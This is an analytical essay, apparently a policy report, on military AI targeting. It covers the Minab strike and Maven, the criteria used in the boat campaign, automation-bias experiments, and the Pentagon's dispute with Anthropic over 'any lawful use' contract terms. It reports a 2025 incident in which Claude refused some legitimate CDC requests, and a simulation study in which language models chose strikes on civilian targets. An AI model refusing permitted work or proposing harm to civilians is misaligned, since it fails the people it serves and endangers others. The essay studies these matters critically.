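Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The military does own the data. But if Maven recommended the site, it did more than store an old record, and staff could reasonably have taken the recommendation to mean that the intelligence was sound.

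After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a later Bloomberg report, these were among dozens of changes the company made with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office. Maven can now help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has added more publicly available information to its targeting process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

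These changes might well have saved the school, which was visible on ordinary maps. But Maven still cannot correct the military's official database. If it flags a mistake, someone has to enter the correction, and nobody did that with the analyst's 2019 note.

#### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October 2026. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the findings to the command in April, according to Cohen. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. President Trump has said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". Admiral Cooper, who leads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

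Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages, and in the third they examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. By early July, the military had not ordered the third stage for Minab. An American official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources said that both could have gone ahead at the same time. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with those involved, though the interviews could have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran avoid the same mistake.

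The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Whether it was a crime depends partly on what the people responsible knew, so the investigation's findings about the warnings could matter a great deal.

### What the same checks can do for a boat

A suspected drug boat usually has no entry in the target database. Analysts may find it only hours before a strike, and must judge it from its route, its behaviour and whatever they know about the people aboard. Officials decide in advance which groups can be targeted. According to the Pentagon inspector general's report for April to June 2026, only designated terrorist organizations may be struck in the boat campaign. The military may also act against groups with other labels, such as "transnational criminal organization", but not in this campaign.

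General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, told Congress in March that the military chooses targets based on both what they are doing and whether the people on board belong to a designated group. In classified briefings, however, officials called most of the men killed in the first strike affiliates, which sounds like a looser standard. The inspector general's report refers both to boats "affiliated" with designated groups and to boats that Southern Command identified as the groups' vessels. A label that officials gave to an organisation therefore extends to people and boats connected with it.

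Southern Command told the inspector general that it could not publicly release the full list of designated groups and their activities, or a full account of its strikes and boardings.

An example shows how much depends on the government's criteria. Suppose four men are on a boat: a gang member who smuggles drugs but has no fighting role, two labourers he hired and a passenger who paid him for a lift. Suppose also that analysts know all this and have made no mistakes.

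| Who counts as a lawful target | Lawful targets on board | Civilians in the collateral damage estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a fighting role in an armed group | 0 | 4 |
| Any member of a designated group | 1 | 3 |
| Members and the people who work for them | 3 | 1 |
| Anyone with a connection to a member | 4 | 0 |

Vetting would reveal no errors in any of the four cases, because the facts are the same in each. Validation checks whether the men fit the official category, so under the broadest definition all of them would pass. The collateral damage estimate would then fall from four to zero, even with the same bomb.

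Positive identification has the same weakness. Doctrine requires "reasonable certainty" that a target is military, but Hegseth's order reportedly requires only reasonable certainty that the men are members or affiliates. A drone crew could be quite sure that a man works for a smuggler and still have no evidence that he is a fighter. The no-strike list is little help at sea because it mainly names fixed places.

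These checks can still prevent factual errors. Careful vetting could show that analysts had confused two boats, that the crew were fishing, or that the passengers were victims of human trafficking. A Pentagon official conceded that the last was possible when asked about the first strike. With more time, analysts could also follow a boat back to port and learn who had hired it.

The checks are better suited to a named individual. In June 2026 an American airstrike in Venezuela, coordinated with that country's government and separate from the boat campaign, killed Héctor Guerrero Flores, the leader of Tren de Aragua. As leader, he was clearly more than an affiliate. Vetting can confirm that a man is Guerrero Flores, but it cannot establish that his gang is an armed group at war with anyone.

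Validation is also supposed to include a legal check, in which military lawyers ask whether a strike complies with the law of war. They could in principle object to an unlawful category of targets, but they review each boat under a presidential order and a Justice Department opinion that have already declared the campaign lawful. Senior officials reportedly overruled even Southern Command's top lawyer, so lawyers below that level can check whether a boat meets the criteria but have little power to reject the criteria.

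#### What happened when a court saw the evidence

In September 2026 American forces boarded several vessels in the eastern Pacific that they described as floating refuelling stations for drug boats. Southern Command said intelligence linked the vessels to Los Choneros, an Ecuadorian gang. American forces handed the crews over to Ecuador and sank the vessels. On 5 September an Ecuadorian judge released 28 crew members from two of the vessels, finding that prosecutors had not shown evidence of a crime, according to Bureaucracy Times' *U.S. Sunk Suspected Trafficking Boats* (2026).

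The ruling does not prove that the American intelligence was wrong. The judge did not decide whether the vessels had served traffickers. A criminal charge requires different evidence from a strike, and some of that evidence may have sunk with the vessels. But the crews were alive to contest the accusation. Four days later, an American strike killed three people on another boat. The military said that intelligence had confirmed the boat's role in trafficking, but it did not name the dead or publish the evidence.

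#### How the assessment counts the dead

The last phase of the targeting cycle, assessment, is supposed to reveal mistakes so that staff can avoid repeating them. Turse (2026) writes in *Total Whitewash* that the Pentagon's latest report on civilian casualties lists no civilian deaths from the boat strikes. Government officials told Turse the report was "sickening" and a "joke".

If the Pentagon treats everyone connected with a designated group as an enemy, it may be applying its own definition correctly when it counts zero civilians. The default label similarly kept official civilian counts low in the drone campaigns.

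The Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing how Southern Command chooses targets. The memo announcing the review, DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), gives its objective as determining whether the military followed the cycle's six phases. (DoW is short for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The review could uncover skipped checks like those at Minab, but PBS reports that it will not examine whether the strikes are legal. If staff followed every step, that would show only that the boats met the government's criteria, not that the people on them were lawful targets.

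## What human review achieves when time is short

Before American forces strike a target, a commander has to approve it, and officials usually cite that approval when asked whether software is choosing whom to kill. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with Admiral Brad Cooper's promise that humans will always decide. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the steps leading to a strike or controls them. The commander's approval is supposed to guarantee that AI only supports those steps. Whether approval guarantees this depends on what the commander could have found out before giving it, and what they could have done about it.

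### When approval counts as a check

A reviewer's approval is a check only if the reviewer would probably have rejected a bad target. To do that, the reviewer has to see the evidence behind the recommendation, have time to question it and be free to refuse.

Reviewers can see the evidence more easily with some software than with others. An officer can check a program that labels a shape in a drone video as a missile launcher by looking at the video. But when a program scores a man on thousands of phone records, the officer can't redo the calculation and may see little more than the score. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another. The criticism that reviewers can't see the evidence applies far more to scoring people than to detecting objects. Writing about language models in the AI Now Institute's *Generative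 AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Heidy Khlaaf says that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation". She doubts that people who double-check a model will catch every mistake.

The evidence also has to be independent of the recommendation. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. That rule is sensible, but such a source can also be wrong, as was the old database that listed the school at Minab as a military building. Common Dreams reported that after that strike, Democratic lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target. They would learn little from a "yes" unless they also knew what the person had looked at.

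An officer can agree to a target after reading its folder, but testing the evidence takes longer because he may need a newer photograph or a call to the analyst who wrote the folder. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, which gave him time to check only that the target was a man. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders had decided how much error to tolerate before any reviewer saw a name.

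An army's procedures can affect a reviewer's freedom to refuse an algorithm's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers write procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers. A reviewer may also be free to dispute the facts of a case but not the category applied to it. The lawyers in the boat campaign, for example, have little power to question the official criteria.

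Official language is vaguer than these conditions. Paul Lushenko, who studies soldiers' attitudes to AI, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" are open to interpretation. Some people argue that designers can build the checks into a weapon. If that counts as human judgement, it might take place months before anyone knows what the target is.

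### The arithmetic of a thousand targets

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one team reviewing 1,000 targets without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. If *k* teams divide the list, each target gets:

86,400 × *k* ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86*k* seconds

Ten teams would have a little over 14 minutes per target. Giving each target an hour would take 42 teams at a time, and working in twelve-hour shifts would roughly double the number of people needed. Quoting 86 seconds as the time officers had assumes there was one team. Outsiders cannot work out the real figure without knowing *k*, the number of teams.

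The calculation also covers only the final review. Many of the targets came from lists that intelligence staff had prepared years before the war, so people could have spent days in total on a given building. Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* stresses this earlier work in the military's defence, and notes that the Army's targeting manual leaves final approval with commanders even when machines help with detection.

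Several checks catch many more mistakes than one if they are independent. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would each notice half of all mistaken targets. If each works from different information, only one mistake in eight gets past all three. If they all rely on the same database entry, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and in the worst case half will get through, as with a single check.

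A short final review can still be useful if its purpose is narrow. An officer comparing this week's satellite image with the one in the target folder might see in 86 seconds that a barracks now has a playground, but he could not establish in that time whether a man belongs to an armed group.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. That seems right for fixed buildings in Iran. The United States decided how many targets to attack on the first day, and most of the buildings would still have been there a day later. Commanders sometimes have no choice about the time, such as when a missile launcher is about to fire and waiting for another photograph may get people killed.

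### Mistakes made with time to spare

The boat strikes hit about one vessel every five or six days. The campaign against Iran was more than 5,000 times faster on its first day. Any mistakes officials have made about the boats did not happen because too many targets were arriving at once.

Analysts may find a boat only a few hours before it reaches land, even though the average gap between strikes is five or six days. But officers who run out of time can let the boat go or ask the Coast Guard to stop it, and at worst one cargo of drugs gets through. The second strike of 2 September 2025, which killed two survivors, was not rushed. Amnesty International USA (2026) objects that the boat strikes appear to be extrajudicial executions, and longer reviews under the same rules would not answer that objection.

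People can also get the facts wrong when they have time. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and some 170 Afghans at Kabul's airport. Intelligence reports had warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and on 29 August American drones followed one around the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching him took one of his stops for an Islamic State safe house and mistook the containers of water he loaded for explosives. When he got home, a missile killed him and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

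The military defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting that it had killed only civilians. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the house two minutes before the strike, but he said a viewer could easily have missed the child.

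The crew and analysts had evidence to examine and far more than 86 seconds to consider it. But once they believed that Ahmadi was a bomber, each stop and each container seemed to confirm it, so watching him for longer gave them more apparent evidence. Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's theory during such operations. The strike is relevant to criticism of targeting software because it shows how badly people can judge a target that no algorithm has recommended.

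### Experiments on automation bias

People may accept a machine's recommendation too readily, which is called automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues tested for both among cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with members of the public from an earlier study.

In that earlier study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave the same test in 2022 to 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, rather than simply falling as people knew more about AI. In this pattern, people with a little knowledge are overconfident, and people with more are better at judging when to rely on the machine. Across the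 full sample, participants were more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the source of the advice as well tested.

For the comparison, the researchers used the 702 people in that sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take the test, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit.

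Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some of the features hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

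The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves:

| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, as a share of rounds in the analysis | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Predicted chance of following the algorithm when it was wrong | 18.2% (95% interval 15.0 to 21.3) | 8.3% (95% interval 4.4 to 12.1) |
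| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of rounds in the analysis | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |

The predicted chances are the most useful figures for a military reviewer, because they cover only the rounds in which the algorithm was wrong. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and trust in it. By this measure, cadets followed bad advice about half as often as the public did, but still about one time in twelve.

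The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study cannot establish that military training caused it. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores partly corrects for this. The cadets were also all volunteers from one American academy, and they took the test three years later, when people had more experience of AI.

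The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), and it made little difference whether the source was human or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested source is sensible in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Officers who respond to such descriptions will make good use of software only if the descriptions are true.

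#### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues probably go too far in concluding, with figures of about 45 per cent for algorithm aversion, that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. They count someone as rejecting correct advice if he does not switch to it, and say they analysed only advice that contradicted his first answer. But 1,592 and 516 are almost exactly the numbers of easier rounds one would expect to include advice from an algorithm, whether or not it contradicted anyone. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include many people who had already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

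People sometimes reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Training officers simply to distrust software would make such mistakes more likely.

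#### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment measured errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, but could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Some staff who relied on Maven before the Minab strike seem to have made an error of omission. The experiment's participants also had no reason to fear a superior, no list of targets to finish and no lives at stake.

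Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a program's errors when the program is more accurate. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and gets 100 wrong. Wary reviewers catch half of the errors, leaving 50. A better program gets ten wrong, but its reviewers trust it and catch one, leaving nine. The better program is still much safer, but human review adds very little to that safety.

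### Language models as planners

The aircraft test had a right answer and only two options. A language model that suggests courses of action can also influence which options an officer considers. Wood and colleagues list this among the dangers of decision-support systems, because the way a system presents a choice can affect the judgement of the person making it. They also mention action bias, the tendency to prefer acting to waiting. An officer given a list of ten possible strikes may compare them with one another and not with holding fire.

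In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what language models might put on such a list. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, acted as countries in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Over several turns they chose military actions, including strikes, and Drinkall recorded how often they chose civilian targets or ones with both civilian and military uses. He also gave each strike a value for the civilian deaths it might cause.

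All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. An officer reviewing Llama's plans would have had nearly four times as many civilian strikes to stop, which supports Drinkall's view that choosing a model is also a choice about legal and moral risk. The average value for civilian deaths rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. A reviewer who compared each plan only with the one before could easily miss that increase.

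These results are weak evidence about the systems the Pentagon uses. The models were commercial versions without military tuning, and newer ones have long since replaced them. Drinkall does not claim to predict how military systems behave, and says there is rarely a single right answer in such crises. The models also acted on their own, so the simulations don't show how many of the strikes on civilian targets an officer would have refused. The results are still a good reason to test a model's proposals before officers have to review them under pressure.

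### Software that looks for mistakes

The strongest argument for using software in review is that it can run routine checks on every target, including those nobody suspects are wrong. A program can look for old photographs, mismatched coordinates and contradictory reports. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, supports using AI to help select targets because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous targeting, also accepts that AI can process information on a scale no human team can match.

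Software could give reviewers more time for each doubtful target. Suppose a program checks 1,000 targets and flags 50 as doubtful. If one team spends 24 hours on those 50, it has almost 29 minutes for each, instead of the 86 seconds it would have if it reviewed all 1,000. A good program might catch most of the outdated entries.

The other 950 targets would then get no human review. If 20 of the 1,000 are wrong and the program flags 15 of them, the other five will go through, and people will have more confidence in them because the software did not flag them. Staff could guard against this by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged targets. If the program instead flags 800 targets, each would get less than two minutes of review, and tired officers might start dismissing the alerts, as senior commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. A system could instead hold back any target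 with outdated imagery until someone had examined a new picture, but commanders would have to accept the delay.

These checks catch factual errors but not errors in how people are categorised. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at machine speed* argues that AI should support but not replace people's judgements about proportionality, military necessity and the rules of engagement.

### The September 2026 hearing

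Critics of military AI, however, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

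Human Rights Watch had argued in June that decision-support software can degrade the human judgement on which compliance with the law depends, because of automation bias and because people cannot see how machine-learning systems reach their results. The West Point results give this some support, since even people who were less prone to automation bias than the public sometimes followed bad advice they could have checked. But the results also suggest that the problem varies between groups, and perhaps that training can reduce it. Neither the experiment nor the testimony shows how often trained targeting staff miss a bad target in practice.

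The military could measure how well staff catch errors when time is short. It could take several hundred old target folders, insert realistic errors into some, and give them all to experienced staff who do not know which contain errors. Staff would work either with or without the software, and would have either 90 seconds or half an hour per target. Researchers would count the bad targets staff approved and the good ones they rejected. If staff catch half the errors without software and 70 per cent with it, about 100 planted errors in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times in five.

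The test would have to include some errors the software does not flag. If staff with the software caught more of the flagged errors than staff without it, and just as many of the unflagged ones, its supporters would have a strong case. If they caught fewer of the unflagged errors, the software would be making people less careful, and the military would have to weigh that loss against the gain. If hardly anyone caught errors in 90 seconds, with or without the software, the witnesses would be right that approval at that speed is not control.

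Wartime records could show whether the results hold outside a test. The most useful records would show how long reviewers spent on each target, which evidence they opened, which alerts they dismissed, and how often they refused a target. A low refusal rate alone would not show that the process is failing, because earlier checks may already have removed most of the bad targets. A low refusal rate among targets that later turned out to be mistakes would be much more worrying.

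A test like this needs an agreed answer key, which is easy to write for a school labelled as a barracks but not for a boat crew. If the researchers based the key on the Pentagon's criteria, a reviewer who refused a strike because the men were civilians would be marked wrong.

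## Contract terms and weapons rules that depend on what counts as lawful

The Pentagon's contracts for AI software also depend on official definitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. In the same memo, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), he told them to use models free of company policies "that may limit lawful military applications". The phrase "any lawful use" excludes unlawful uses but does not list them. During an operation, the government's own lawyers nearly always decide what is lawful.

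Suppose a company had licensed a language model for any lawful use in June 2025. If an officer had then used it to pick suspected smugglers to kill, he would have had no legal advice supporting him, and the company could have called it a breach of contract. In September the Justice Department advised that the boat strikes were lawful. The officer could then have made the same request and treated it as a permitted use. Nobody would have had to amend the contract or tell the company, which could not have read the secret opinion. The opinion would not have changed the meaning of a clause that banned a specific use, such as choosing people to kill.

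A judge could find that the executive's opinion of what is "lawful" was wrong and that the Pentagon had broken the contract. But that ruling would probably come long after the disputed use, as Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek money later. Many military AI deals reportedly use a looser form called an "other transaction" agreement, which has only the dispute process that the parties negotiated. The people a strike kills are not parties to the contract, so their families cannot enforce it.

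### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 the military terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

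In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a contract that permits all lawful uses would not address them either.

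Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. Claude was still in the Maven Smart System when the war with Iran began the following morning.

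Congress created the supply chain label to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. One of the laws defines the risk as an "adversary" subverting such a system, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, justified applying the label to Anthropic, an American company. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days later, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

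### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond what the law allowed. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from any supplier it chooses.

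The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. In its order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the court identified Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the reason for the designation. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the majority considered balancing the risks of new technology to be the defence secretary's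 job.

In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The September ruling stands unless it does. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

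Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. Neither ruling stops the Pentagon from demanding "any lawful use", and the Pentagon can avoid another dispute by buying only from companies that agree to that term.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the country fights. Trump and Hegseth mixed this argument with insults, but it is a serious one. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company sees little of the intelligence behind an operation. If every vendor set its own limits, commanders would have to track what each program was allowed to do, and another company might forbid something that most Americans support. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may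 decline the military's business but objects to one becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Michael also worried that the military would come to rely on a model and then be unable to use it in an emergency. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That arrangement would not work for air defence. The government's lawyers also pointed to an incident in 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but the incident shows that a company's safeguards can get in the way of legitimate government work.

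Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and offered to help the military switch to another vendor. His position on autonomous weapons resembles an aircraft maker's refusal to certify a plane for a load it cannot carry. The surveillance limit is harder to defend as a warning about the product, because it reflected Anthropic's judgement about what the law should forbid, and the company would presumably still object if Claude became very good at surveillance.

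The objection to a private veto is strongest when a company can interfere with an operation, and Anthropic could not. It could not see or block the Pentagon's requests to Claude, so its limits were only promises from the customer. The democratic argument is also a weak defence of "any lawful use", because Congress is elected too. Congress has not authorised force against the cartels, and the lawyers who declared the boat strikes lawful are unelected and wrote in secret. If voters' representatives should set the limits, the best place for them is a public statute, which is roughly what Tillipman recommends.

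### What Anthropic's two limits would have allowed

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, it could have used Claude to help choose boat crews to kill. Suppose analysts gave Claude intercepted messages between Venezuelan fishermen and asked it to list everyone in contact with a designated terrorist organization and rank the boats those people were likely to be on. Suppose an officer then approved a strike on the top-ranked boat. The limit on surveillance would not apply because the fishermen are not Americans. The strike would not be autonomous warfare because a person ordered it. Anthropic's terms also expressly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence.

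There is no public evidence that anyone used Claude in this way against the boats. But the military did use it under these terms in the war with Iran, and according to press reports cited by CSIS, it was also used in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of the company's technology in one operation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. Defense One argues that Amodei's emphasis on reliable decisions to use lethal force is too narrow, because people approved the target at Minab and the process moved too fast for them to check it.

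The surveillance limit could matter more inside the United States. If officials labelled a domestic political movement terrorist and wanted to search millions of Americans' records for its supporters, Anthropic's terms would forbid the search. Under "any lawful use", whether it was allowed would depend on the government's lawyers. Even under Anthropic's terms, the parties might disagree about what counts as "mass" surveillance. An official could describe a three-hop search, which covers a suspect's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts, as targeted even though it can take in a whole city.

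A company could refuse to let its model help select people to kill unless Congress had authorised the conflict. That condition would apply regardless of what executive branch lawyers considered lawful. But it would also make the company a judge of whom the United States may fight, a role the Pentagon does not want a vendor to have. Congress could avoid that objection by imposing the same condition by law.

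### The terms OpenAI, Google and SpaceX accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth designated Anthropic. A clause quoted in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* allows the Pentagon to use the company's system "for all lawful purposes". The published wording also refers to existing rules on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence oversight. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments that bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, and bar its intelligence agencies from using it at all without a new agreement.

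Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" could exempt surveillance that is a by-product of another task. The restriction on intelligence agencies is more relevant to the boat campaign, because it covers the National Security Agency, which helps with the strikes. But the restriction does not appear to stop Southern Command's staff from using OpenAI's models to sort intelligence that the agency collected.

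OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which would protect it from later changes. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* doubts that a court would enforce this, because contract law does not usually work that way, and adds that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. Even if a court did enforce it, the wording would not prevent new interpretations of existing law. The Justice Department's opinion on the boats did not change any statute. Its lawyers presented it as an explanation of what the law already allowed, so a contract that froze the law in August 2025 would have been just as open to the new interpretation in September.

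OpenAI may get more protection from its technology. The company says it provides the models only through the cloud, monitors how the Pentagon uses them and can run software that checks for forbidden uses. Its contract wording is looser than Anthropic's was, but it has some technical control, while Anthropic had no means of enforcing its terms. It is unclear, however, which term would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful. Under Hegseth's memo, such constraints are a reason not to use a model. Altman has told his employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

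Much less is public about the other two companies. CSIS gives no terms for their agreements to supply models on classified networks. By February 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX, had reportedly agreed to lift their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. A senior defence official said that one of the three, which the official did not name, had also accepted "all lawful" terms for classified work. Hegseth's 180-day deadline passed in July, so newer contracts should contain the clause if officials followed his order.

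The policy may also spread beyond the military. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's own policies.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. CNN reported in 2026 that that version was still in effect. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

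The directive does not specify how much judgement is "appropriate". It does not require a person to approve every attack, since autonomous weapons by definition select and engage targets on their own. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on and what kinds of target it may attack. A Pentagon official told CNN that a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this.

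Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, but these usually do not need that approval. They can include weapons that find possible targets, point them out to an operator or help prioritise them. A separate program that ranks names or boats is not itself a weapon, so it largely falls outside the directive, even if an officer uses its list to aim a missile that is covered.

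| System | One of the uses Anthropic refused? | Covered by Directive 3000.09? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that chooses boats and attacks them by itself | Yes | Yes, usually with senior review |
| A missile that homes in on a boat an officer chose | No | Yes, usually without senior review |
| Software that ranks boats for an officer to approve | No | Largely not |
| Software that searches millions of Americans' messages for gang contacts | Yes | No |

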